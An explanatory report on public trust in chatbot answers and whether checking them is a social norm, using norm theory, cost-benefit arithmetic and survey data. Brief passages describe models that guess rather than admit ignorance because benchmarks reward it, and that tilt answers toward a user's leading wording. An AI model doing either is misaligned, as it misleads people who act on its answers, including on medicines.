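# Checking AI answers: what the public expects, and how social norms of trust in chatbots form

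## What it would mean for checking AI answers to be a social norm

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary prose, and people act on the answers or pass them on. A social norm is an unwritten rule that people prefer to follow because they believe that enough others follow it and think people should. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them daily. In the six countries with earlier data in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), published in October, 51% of people now use a chatbot every week. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share who had used one to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 38%.

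Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father can take two medicines together. Within seconds, it gives a clear, confident answer that he can. She copies the answer into the family's group chat, where her father, two brothers and an aunt will read it, and goes back to work. Medical questions to chatbots are common. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the survey behind the June report, 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all US adults, said they use chatbots to get medical advice.

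The woman both trusted the answer and relied on it. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system's answers will serve one's purpose, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or passing it on. The two often go together, but a person in a hurry can rely on an answer that she half doubts. In the Reuters Institute survey, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, as Simon notes, yet only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% said they used it because it gave a faster and easier answer.

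She did not check the answer. Checking means comparing an AI answer with something independent of it before acting on it or passing it on. She could have done this by reading the leaflet in the box or ringing a pharmacist. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count as checking, because both replies come from the same source.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

The answer in the group chat may well be right, but a wrong one could read just as smoothly. A language model, the system underneath a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and a plausible continuation can be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages. During the first training on text, a model will produce some falsehoods wherever it cannot distinguish false statements from true ones. Later, developers tune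 and compare models on tests, most of which give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

On a test that gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 marks from a guess and 0 from admitting ignorance, so it scores better by guessing. If the test also took away a mark for each wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 marks, and admitting ignorance would score better. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the people who run the leading tests to change the scoring.

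*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other explanations, including a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to human ratings. Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so if the woman typed "these two are fine together, aren't they?", she may have tilted the answer towards yes. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but these help her only if the wording of the answer reflects them.

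### Habit, conviction, norm and law

If she instead read the leaflet's section on interactions before forwarding the answer, she might be acting from habit, because she always looks things up. She might personally believe that people have a duty to check medical advice before passing it on, whatever anyone else thinks. Perhaps people in her family check such things and would think less of her if she didn't, which would make it a social norm. Or a law might require her to check, with a formal penalty if she doesn't.

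An onlooker could not tell these cases apart, because the woman reads the leaflet in all of them. They differ in what would happen if she learned that nobody else in the family checks and that nobody minds if she doesn't. She would keep checking if she did it out of habit or conviction, and a law would still bind her, but she would stop if her reason was a social norm.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, builds her definition on this dependence. She brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to do so, she writes, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets these conditions:

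1. They know that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that:
   - they believe that a large enough part of P follows R (the *empirical expectation*), and
   - they believe that a large enough part of P expects them to follow R (the *normative expectation*). Some people also need to believe that these others may penalise them for breaking it.

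In the normative case, when Bicchieri says that others expect someone to follow a rule, she means they think that person has an obligation to follow it, not just that they predict it. She sets no number for "large enough", and each person may have a different threshold. The population matters too, since a rule can be a norm among hospital pharmacists but not in a family chat.

On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. If every member of the family would check if the others did, but each believes that the others don't, then the norm exists and no one checks. Low rates of checking therefore do not, on their own, prove that there is no norm.

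Bicchieri also limits social norms to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The family chat seems to fit. Checking costs the sender some minutes, and much of the benefit goes to whoever reads the message. Her example of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma, and two relatives who both forward answers can stand in for her players. Your payoff comes first in each cell:

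| | The other checks | The other forwards unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **You check** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You forward unchecked** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other person does, you get more by forwarding unchecked (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Two people who care only about these numbers therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by checking. Someone who follows a norm ranks the outcomes differently. She most prefers that both check, then that neither does, then that only she skips it, and last that only she checks. If both people have this ranking, each does best by doing what the other does. Both checking and neither checking can therefore be stable, and which one they get depends on what each expects of the other.

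If the woman had asked about her own medicines, most of this would not apply. Both the effort of checking and the harm from a mistake would fall on her, so "you should check" would be advice to be prudent, much like "you should drive on the same side as everyone else". A norm of checking matters most when people pass answers on or act on them for someone else.

### What people do and what people approve of

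Social psychologists mostly use a different pair of terms, which come from Robert Cialdini. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separate the *descriptive norm*, what most people do, from the *injunctive norm*, what most people approve or disapprove of. They argue that descriptive norms influence people because common behaviour is evidence of what is sensible in a situation, while injunctive norms do so because approval and disapproval carry the prospect of reward or penalty.

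Cialdini's and Bicchieri's terms map onto each other fairly well. An empirical expectation is a person's belief about the descriptive norm in her group, and a normative expectation is her belief about the injunctive norm. *Let's (not) get together!*, a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, links the terms in this way. But a group may have one of Cialdini's norms without the other, such as a descriptive norm of checking with no injunctive one. Bicchieri's social norm requires both expectations, plus a preference that depends on them. She also uses "descriptive norm" differently from Cialdini, for practices such as fashions, which people follow because others do but don't feel obliged to follow.

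Both expectations are beliefs about other people, and such beliefs can be wrong. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group share the same mistake about what most of them think, feel or privately do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early case from Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport. Most white members of college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but most kept voting to exclude them. Those in favour were the majority but believed they were the minority. In a case Bicchieri cites, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

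People seem likely to make errors of this kind about checking, because it happens out of sight. The father, the brothers and the aunt see a message, but not whether anyone read a leaflet before sending it. They could all be careful and each think the others are careless, or they could all skip the check and each assume the sender had done it.

### Five questions

These definitions suggest a five-part test. Each part needs its own measurement, since a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to another.

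| Question | What it measures | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people check? | Behaviour | Give people a task with a chatbot and record whether they consult another source before they act on the answer or forward it |
| Do they think they should? | Personal belief about duty | "Is it wrong to pass on a chatbot's medical answer without checking it?" |
| Do they believe that others check? | Empirical expectation | "Out of 100 people in your group, how many check such an answer before passing it on?" |
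| Do they believe that others think they should? | Normative expectation | "Out of 100 people in your group, how many would say that it is wrong not to check?" |
| Is there a penalty for not checking? | Sanction | Describe someone who forwarded a wrong answer, tell only half the participants that she had checked it, and compare how the two halves judge her |

The wording has to name a group. *The G-NORM Scale*, a questionnaire on gender norms, includes the statements that most girls in this community marry before 18 and that most people in this community believe girls should. "People in general" is too broad, because the woman with the medicines probably cares what her family thinks but hardly at all what the nation thinks.

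People also tend to put little effort into guessing about others. One remedy is to pay them for accuracy. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, describe a method by Bicchieri and Chavez in which participants say what they consider fair, what they expect others to do, and then what they think most participants would call fair. They earn money when their guesses about the others are right. Researchers need true figures from the same group to determine the payments, and also to detect pluralistic ignorance, which shows up as a gap between the average guess and the truth. Finding that people who check give higher guesses than people who don't is not enough to show pluralistic ignorance. That difference is the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself, and it can occur whether or not the group's average guess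 is wrong.

Social penalties range from gossip to ostracism, but Bicchieri allows that a group may never enforce a norm, since some people comply merely because they accept others' expectations as legitimate. The absence of a penalty is evidence against a norm of checking but doesn't rule one out. A penalty is evidence for the norm only if it is for failing to check, so it wouldn't count if the aunt thought less of the woman just for using a chatbot.

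Even five clear answers would not show whether a person's preference for checking depends on what they expect others to do and think. To test that, researchers have to change those expectations and see whether behaviour changes too. Andrighetto and Vriens recommend vignettes, short invented situations in which the experimenter varies what other people do and think. Researchers could tell some participants that most of a family group check medical answers and tell others that few do, and separately vary whether the group disapproves of forwarding unchecked answers. If people say they would check mainly when most of the group checks and the group disapproves of not checking, that suggests a social norm. If only the group's behaviour matters, checking looks more like a convention or a fashion, and if neither matters, habit or conviction is the likelier explanation. The weakness of this method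 is that it records what people say they would do in an imaginary family.

### Why "most people say one should check" is not enough

A survey may well find that a large majority think people should check what a chatbot tells them, but that would measure only personal beliefs, which are a poor guide to whether a norm is in force. Bicchieri asks her readers to imagine a country where bribery is common and tolerated, even though many people condemn it and the law forbids it. Knowing that someone there condemns bribes would not tell you whether they will pay one. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the real example of organ donation, which many people think is noble but far fewer sign up for.

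Cialdini and colleagues produced such a gap on purpose. They put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage, where they had either covered the floor with litter or cleaned it, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the floor was littered, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. When a member of the research team first dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, which drew their eyes to the floor, the difference widened to 54% against 6%. The experimenters switched the state of the floor every two hours, so visitors in the two conditions presumably disapproved of littering about equally, but they saw different evidence of what other people had done.

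A norm doesn't require majority approval either, and can hold with little private support. Bicchieri describes women who wear a veil even though they dislike it and don't think one ought to wear it, because each believes the others regard it as a religious duty.

The word "should" is also ambiguous. Someone who tells a pollster that people should check AI answers may mean that checking is wise or that people owe it to others to check. Only the second meaning is relevant to a social norm. Researchers can separate the two by asking both whether checking would have been a good idea and whether the woman wronged her family by forwarding the answer unchecked.

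## When a chatbot's answer deserves trust, and how people judge it

The woman forwarded the answer about her father's medicines without checking it. Whether that was wise depends partly on how likely the chatbot was to be wrong. Engineers have studied this kind of problem in automated machinery for decades. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, also treat trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt someone. People who understood a machine completely could work out when to use it. Lee and See argue that when a machine is too complicated for that, trust guides how much people rely on it.

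*Misuse* is relying on a machine for something it can't do well, and *disuse* is turning down help it could have given. Someone who avoids both has *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. In a strict version of this idea, trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, traces that version to work by Muir in 1987.

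Let r(k) be the share of a chatbot's answers to questions of kind k that are right, and let t(k) be the chance that a user gives such an answer of being right. By the strict standard, the user's trust is calibrated if t(k) = r(k) for every k. Matching averages is not enough. Suppose a chatbot is right about 98% of recipes and 70% of bus times, and a man who asks equally often about both believes it is right 84% of the time on each. His average is correct, but he will doubt good recipes and rely on wrong bus times. Nobody meets the strict standard, so it is more useful to ask whether people at least trust the chatbot more on the kinds of questions it gets right more often.

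Factory operators get help with this. Gulati and Oliver (2026) point out in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that operators have formal training, standard procedures and certification, and usually know what their machine is for and where its limits are. The woman with the medicines had none of this, but she had the option of checking the answer before she accepted or ignored it.

### When a check is worth its cost

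Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, and c the cost of checking. Someone who acts without checking can expect to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c every time, and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so she can expect to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

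p × L × d > c

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. The formula leaves out the chance that a check makes someone reject a right answer. If that happens with probability f and causes a loss of M, the right side becomes c + (1 − p) × f × M. This could matter if, for example, the woman misread the leaflet and her father went without a medicine he needed.

A cook who has run out of buttermilk asks a chatbot for a substitute. Using invented but seemingly reasonable numbers, suppose the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a failed batch of pancakes costs $5, checking a cookery site would catch 90% of errors, and the two minutes this takes are worth $0.50. The expected saving from checking is 0.05 × $5 × 0.9 ≈ $0.23, which is less than the value of the time, so the cook should make the pancakes without checking. *Overreliance* means acting on wrong answers that a worthwhile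 check would have caught, so this isn't overreliance even if the pancakes fail. But if a guest has a milk allergy, the loss from a wrong answer is far larger, and the cook should look it up.

Now suppose the woman asks how many tablets of a painkiller her father can take in a day. She puts the chance of a wrong answer at 2%. Most wrong answers would do him little harm, but a few could put him in hospital, so let the average loss be $10,000. Checking the leaflet would catch 95% of errors and take five minutes of her time, worth $1.50. The expected saving from checking is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.95 = $190, more than a hundred times the cost.

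That sum includes the harm to her father. If she counted only what she stood to lose, perhaps $50 worth of embarrassment, the saving would be 0.02 × 50 × 0.95 = $0.95, and she wouldn't bother to check. A social norm of checking could resolve this conflict between her interests and her father's.

Chatbots will presumably keep improving, which lowers p. The table shows the expected saving from a check in each example as p falls and everything else stays the same.

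| Chance that the answer is wrong | Recipe (a check costs $0.50) | Medicine dose (a check costs $1.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.90 | $1,900 |
| 5% | $0.23 | $475 |
| 2% | $0.09 | $190 |
| 0.1% | less than $0.01 | $9.50 |
| 0.01% | less than $0.01 | $0.95 |

Checking the recipe stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 1 answer in 9 is wrong, and checking the dose once fewer than about 1 in 6,300 is. So as chatbots improve, a sensible person checks fewer kinds of answers and stops checking the high-stakes ones last. But the other quantities may change too. If people respond to a tenfold fall in errors by asking questions with ten times as much at stake, checking is worth as much as before. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower d.

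#### When the check is another AI

Checking one chatbot's answer by asking another takes seconds, but d is low if the two systems make the same mistakes. If the second chatbot repeated every error, d would be 0 and the check would be worthless. If it repeats the first one's errors 80% of the time, d is 0.2, and the expected saving for the painkiller falls from $190 to $40. This is still more than the few cents the check costs, so asking a second chatbot is better than doing nothing, but it's much less useful than checking the leaflet.

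The difference is clearer in the woman's remaining doubt. If neither the leaflet nor the second chatbot ever contradicts a right answer, agreement from the leaflet lowers the chance of error from 2% to about 0.1%. Agreement from the second chatbot lowers it only to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.98), or about 1.6%. Two matching chatbot answers probably feel like much stronger evidence than this small drop justifies.

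Different chatbots sometimes make the same error. In a 2024 experiment described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fabricated studies of it online. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one line stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots' answers described the condition as real. Two chatbots that drew on those papers would have given matching answers, but a person who opened one of the papers had a fair chance of noticing that it was fake.

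### How often chatbots are wrong

The formula requires a value for p, and published error rates are hard to convert into one. The most recent figures are for health. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) covers an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts rated the 250 answers and judged 49.6% of them problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

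A January 2026 study in the Lancet tested chatbots on fabricated medical claims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of the claims as true, and the least reliable accepted more than half.

Tiller's team deliberately chose questions that attract misinformation, and the Lancet researchers measured how often chatbots go along with a falsehood, so neither figure measures how often ordinary health answers are wrong. The error rate is probably much lower for a question like how long a cold lasts. "Somewhat problematic" may also describe an answer that would not harm someone who followed it. Tiller's team tested the chatbots in February 2025, and their makers have since replaced those versions.

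Outside health, *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who made charts from data with ChatGPT. The researchers classed 32 of the beginners' prompts as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and ChatGPT recognised a problem in only 8 of them. This shows how a user's own mistake can pass into the result, though it isn't an error rate for answers either.

Chatbot answers are hard to judge partly because someone has to decide what to count. An answer may contain twenty statements, one of them false. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) proposes a method for chatbots that search the web. Researchers split each answer into its smallest separate claims, test whether the cited source supports each one, and rate the source's credibility. The last step is necessary because a source can fully support a false claim, as with bixonimania.

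To decide whether to check an answer, a person only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. For the painkiller, the threshold is 1 wrong answer in 6,300. If 19.6% of answers about doses were seriously wrong, the leaflet would still be worth reading even after a chatbot cut that rate a thousandfold. For the pancakes, the threshold is 1 in 9. A chatbot's error rate on cookery could be above or below that, but little is at stake either way.

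### How far people say they trust the answers

Most Americans say in polls that they don't trust AI much. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI. Only 21% chose "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports that 36% do not trust AI at all, up 9 points since the previous August, and another 27% trust it only a little.

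The wording of the question makes a large difference. For NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), pollsters asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trust information provided by AI. Half had at least "some trust", but only 5% had "a lot". People who told NORC "some trust" may well have told Quinnipiac "only some of the time", which sounds like distrust.

This may also explain an odd difference between the two polls. In NORC's poll, trust rises steeply with education. 61% of people with a bachelor's degree had some or a lot of trust, against 41% of those with no education beyond high school. In Quinnipiac's poll, graduates are barely more likely than others to trust AI most or almost all of the time (22% against 19%). They are more likely to trust it "only some of the time" (58% against 44%) and less likely to say "hardly ever" (19% against 32%). So education seems to be linked to partial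 trust rather than outright distrust, but hardly at all to high trust.

None of these polls can show whether the public trusts AI too much or too little. Trusting it "only some of the time" could be right for someone who asks about contested health topics and far too cautious for someone who asks about spelling. To measure calibration, researchers would have to show people many answers, ask how likely each one is to be correct, and check whether, for example, about 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct were correct.

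#### Users and non-users

People who use chatbots trust them far more than people who don't. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, finds that only 20% of people across its markets trust news from AI chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. The overall figure is close to the non-users' figure because only 10% of people get news from a chatbot in a given week. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who never use it.

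Trust and chatbot use may be linked because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, or because using a chatbot makes people trust it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a poll taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The first has some support. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans why they don't use chatbots, a majority of non-users cited possible inaccuracies. Quinnipiac University also found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while trust hardly changed. If use quickly made people more trusting, average trust should have risen too, unless something else lowered it. Bad publicity could have done so, since views of AI's effects grew more negative over the same year.

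Even chatbot users don't necessarily think the answers are accurate. In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2026, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of those who get health information from chatbots called it extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called the tools very convenient. In a later Pew survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026), such users generally found the information useful. People can reasonably hold both views, because answers that are usually right can be useful to someone who knows when to doubt them.

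Trusting a chatbot's answers is also different from thinking AI is good for information in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from June and July 2026, found that 51% of US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the accuracy of news and information online over the next ten years, while 12% expected a positive one. Heavy users were nearly as pessimistic, with 49% expecting a negative impact and 19% a positive one. Presumably many of them worry about what other people do with AI rather than about the answers they get themselves.

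### What people think happens when they ask a question

People need a rough idea of how a chatbot works to predict where it will go wrong, and most people have the wrong idea. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026) analysed their data in *How do people think AI works?*. Only 28% correctly chose that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply.

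People who think of a chatbot as a database expect the wrong kinds of errors. A database gives a wrong answer when somebody entered a wrong fact, and it returns nothing when it has no entry. A language model can answer fluently even about a drug that its training text barely mentioned. Someone who expects it to work like a database will therefore take a detailed answer as a sign that the information exists.

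Mishra suspects that this mistake leads people to trust answers without good reason. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that people who think answers come from a database trust chatbots more. The belief is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Even then, a model writes the reply from the search results and can misstate them.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct people's misconceptions about them. Among regular users, 27% gave the right answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that AI systems can make things up (52% compared with 49%).

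Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found the same pattern a year later. Between July 5 and August 1, 2026, researchers asked 5,154 adults whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, but 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, concluded that use appears to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

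Her conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because the survey compares different people and doesn't follow anyone from their first use onward. People who are comfortable with technology may be quicker to start using AI every day. The participants also came from an online panel that wasn't a random sample. Still, daily users scored only one point better than everyone else, so they probably didn't learn much from use. But the test covered general facts about AI rather than the ability to judge answers, and a person could fail it and still have noticed that her chatbot is unreliable about bus times.

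### What people go by when they judge an answer

Most users can't see how a chatbot produced an answer, so they have to judge it by what they can observe. Gulati and Oliver argue that four things produce most of the trust in chatbots: fluent language, human-like social cues, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. They compare a chatbot to a skilled salesperson who works for the company that deploys it. They base their argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and their claim that people trust chatbots more readily than industrial machines seems to conflict with the polls. Both could be true if people are wary of AI in general but much less wary of a particular answer that looks good.

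#### A friendly tone

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one of these cues directly. They told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a prepared list, and it always replied with false information. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned participants to eight groups of about 60, varying how conversational the assistant was (low or high) and what came with its answer: nothing, a small warning icon, a verification button that participants had to click before continuing, or a verification button that they could choose to click. Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant and its information.

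*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants who got the more conversational assistant found its false information more credible, even when the claims were absurd. One such claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao and Sundar explain this with the *negative machine heuristic*, their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A chatty reply makes people less likely to think of this rule, so they are less suspicious than they would normally be of a machine.

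Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to verify the answer. The warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to click did so, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with. That can't explain a fall in trust in the group that had to click, because everyone in that group clicked.

The finding about tone matters more for calibration. The answers were equally false in both conditions, so tone carried no information about p, yet it changed people's trust. The experiment doesn't show whether a friendly tone also makes people more willing to believe true answers. If it does, it would reduce disuse while increasing misuse, and whether that is harmful on balance would depend on how often the chatbot is right. The participants were also asking somebody else's question for a study. The woman asking about her own father might have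 read the reply more carefully, or been more grateful for a warm one.

#### Obedience, citations and hedging words

Beginners in *Vibe Visualizing* rated their confidence in ChatGPT's charts at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93, although many of the charts had faults. In interviews, seven of them took ChatGPT's ability to follow their instructions as a sign that they could trust it, and others went by how clear the chart looked. Following instructions is an especially bad cue for beginners, because someone who doesn't know which chart suits the data may ask for the wrong one and then think the system is reliable for producing it.

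Citations ought to be a better sign, since a reader can check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants put questions to a chatbot and trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations the researchers had picked at random. Participants who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less. The paper's explanation is that sceptical people are the ones who check, but what they found may also have made some of them sceptical. A citation that nobody opens is only weak evidence, because the reader is assuming that it supports the answer.

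A chatbot can also put its uncertainty into words, which would be the most direct help in estimating p if people and chatbots used the words the same way. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that where a chatbot uses "likely" for a chance of about 80%, people take the word to mean about 65%. If the chatbot's 80% is accurate, p is 20%, but the reader will think it is 35%. For the pancakes this wouldn't matter, since both numbers are above the threshold of 1 in 9. But if checking the recipe took five minutes instead of two, the threshold would be about 28%, and the reader would look up an answer that wasn't worth checking.

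### Whether experience corrects the judgement

With many machines, people learn from their mistakes. Two recent studies tracked people's trust in a chatbot as they used it, one over four weeks and the other in a session spent looking for its faults.

For *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedish and Norwegian adults under 31 to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, in their everyday lives for four weeks in 2024. None had used it much before. They answered open-ended questions after one week, halfway through and at the end, and 25 completed all three rounds. The researchers sorted the 1,126 responses into themes and looked at how each person's views had changed.

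Most participants thought My AI was good enough for everyday suggestions, but many were reluctant to rely on it for complex or scientific facts. One wrote that he could make "a banger carbonara" from its recipe. Another used it only for ideas because he couldn't verify what it told him. By the formula above, it is roughly right to trust My AI for recipes but not for facts. People's expectations also affected how they judged it. Those who treated it as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social companion were more forgiving.

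Over the four weeks, the participants' trust moved in different directions. Some found it more natural to ask My AI things and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, a lack of openness about data, and advertising. Much of what bothered participants was unrelated to accuracy. Nearly everyone was unsure what Snapchat did with their conversations, and a few disliked the chatbot's flattery. So someone who says they trust a chatbot less than before may not have learned anything about its accuracy. The study had 27 participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can show that trust changes in different directions but not how common each change is.

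Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 participants in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants used a tool the researchers supplied, could talk to the chatbot about anything, and flagged whatever they objected to. They held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects from their everyday use, and often did not find the problems they expected.

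Participants on the whole rated the chatbot more trustworthy after the session than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the study from one of the universities involved, describes people who treated a set of trick questions as a personal audit. They looked for glaring failures, such as political favouritism or help with a crime, and could miss subtler ones, such as social bias. A professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations reassured them.

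It can be rational to trust a chatbot more after checking it and finding no errors, and even someone who did find one may have expected worse, but the size of the increase matters. If a chatbot gets 5% of a certain kind of question wrong, a person who asks it ten such questions has a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.95 to the power of 10). Ten right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, since a chatbot that bad would still get all ten right one time in twenty. By the same standard, it would take about 300 questions without a mistake to put the upper limit at 1%, and about 19,000 to reach the painkiller's threshold of 1 in 6,300.

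A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of looking for faults from the effect of spending a pleasant hour with a helpful chatbot. The pleasant hour may have had the larger effect, since trust rose even among people who had found something wrong. Participants did roughly what an ordinary user does in her first few weeks, though they put in more effort and had been told to be suspicious, and most became more trusting.

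The arithmetic also holds only if the person recognises a wrong answer. The cook will find out about the buttermilk at breakfast, but the woman who asked about her father's medicines may never find out, because if he feels unwell a week later, there could be many other reasons. Unless she looks the answer up, she will probably remember it as another time the chatbot was right.

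## How often people check AI answers

Most of what researchers know about how often people check AI answers comes from asking them, and most people say they check at least sometimes. The few records of what people actually do show far less checking than those replies suggest.

### What people say they do

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. In the survey, conducted in May 2025, they asked how often people used each of seven ways to verify a chatbot's answer: looking the matter up online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, seeing what others had written, comparing several chatbots, talking to a friend or relative, talking to an expert, and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Only 39 people said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did.

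The other 947 checked some of the time, a group that ranges from a man who once looked up a film's release date to a nurse who looks up nearly every dose. Asking the chatbot how confident it is isn't really checking, but it was one of the two least common steps, so leaving it out would probably change the results little.

The same people also rated their agreement with statements about checking on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a better idea of where they stand between "never" and "always". Agreement with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41. They agreed almost as much that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10) and that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false (3.12). People who check only when something seems obviously false will miss plausible errors, which are the ones checking is meant to catch.

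People didn't seem much bothered by the time checking takes (2.92) or by being unsure how to do it (2.70). Most had some reason to check, since 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. That figure leaves out people who received such information without recognising it.

A smaller survey gives a higher rate. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily, whether they agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Of these, 67.3% agreed and 10.5% disagreed. When asked what kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas.

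Only 8.5% said they rarely verify. These answers look very different from those of Warren and colleagues' respondents, only 1.4% of whom said they always verify. However, someone who always checks facts but never checks creative ideas could truthfully give both answers. The answer about creative ideas is also odd, because there is usually nothing to check a creative idea against. Some participants may have taken "verify" to mean reading the output and deciding whether they liked it.

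### Clicks on the links in an AI answer

Much of the evidence is about how often people click on sources, because clicks are easier to count than checks. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the ordinary results, with links to some of its sources. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), researchers asked people in six countries who had seen such an answer in the past week how often they clicked through to the sources. About 33% said always or often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 24 said they often clicked through, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

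Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the Google searches of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

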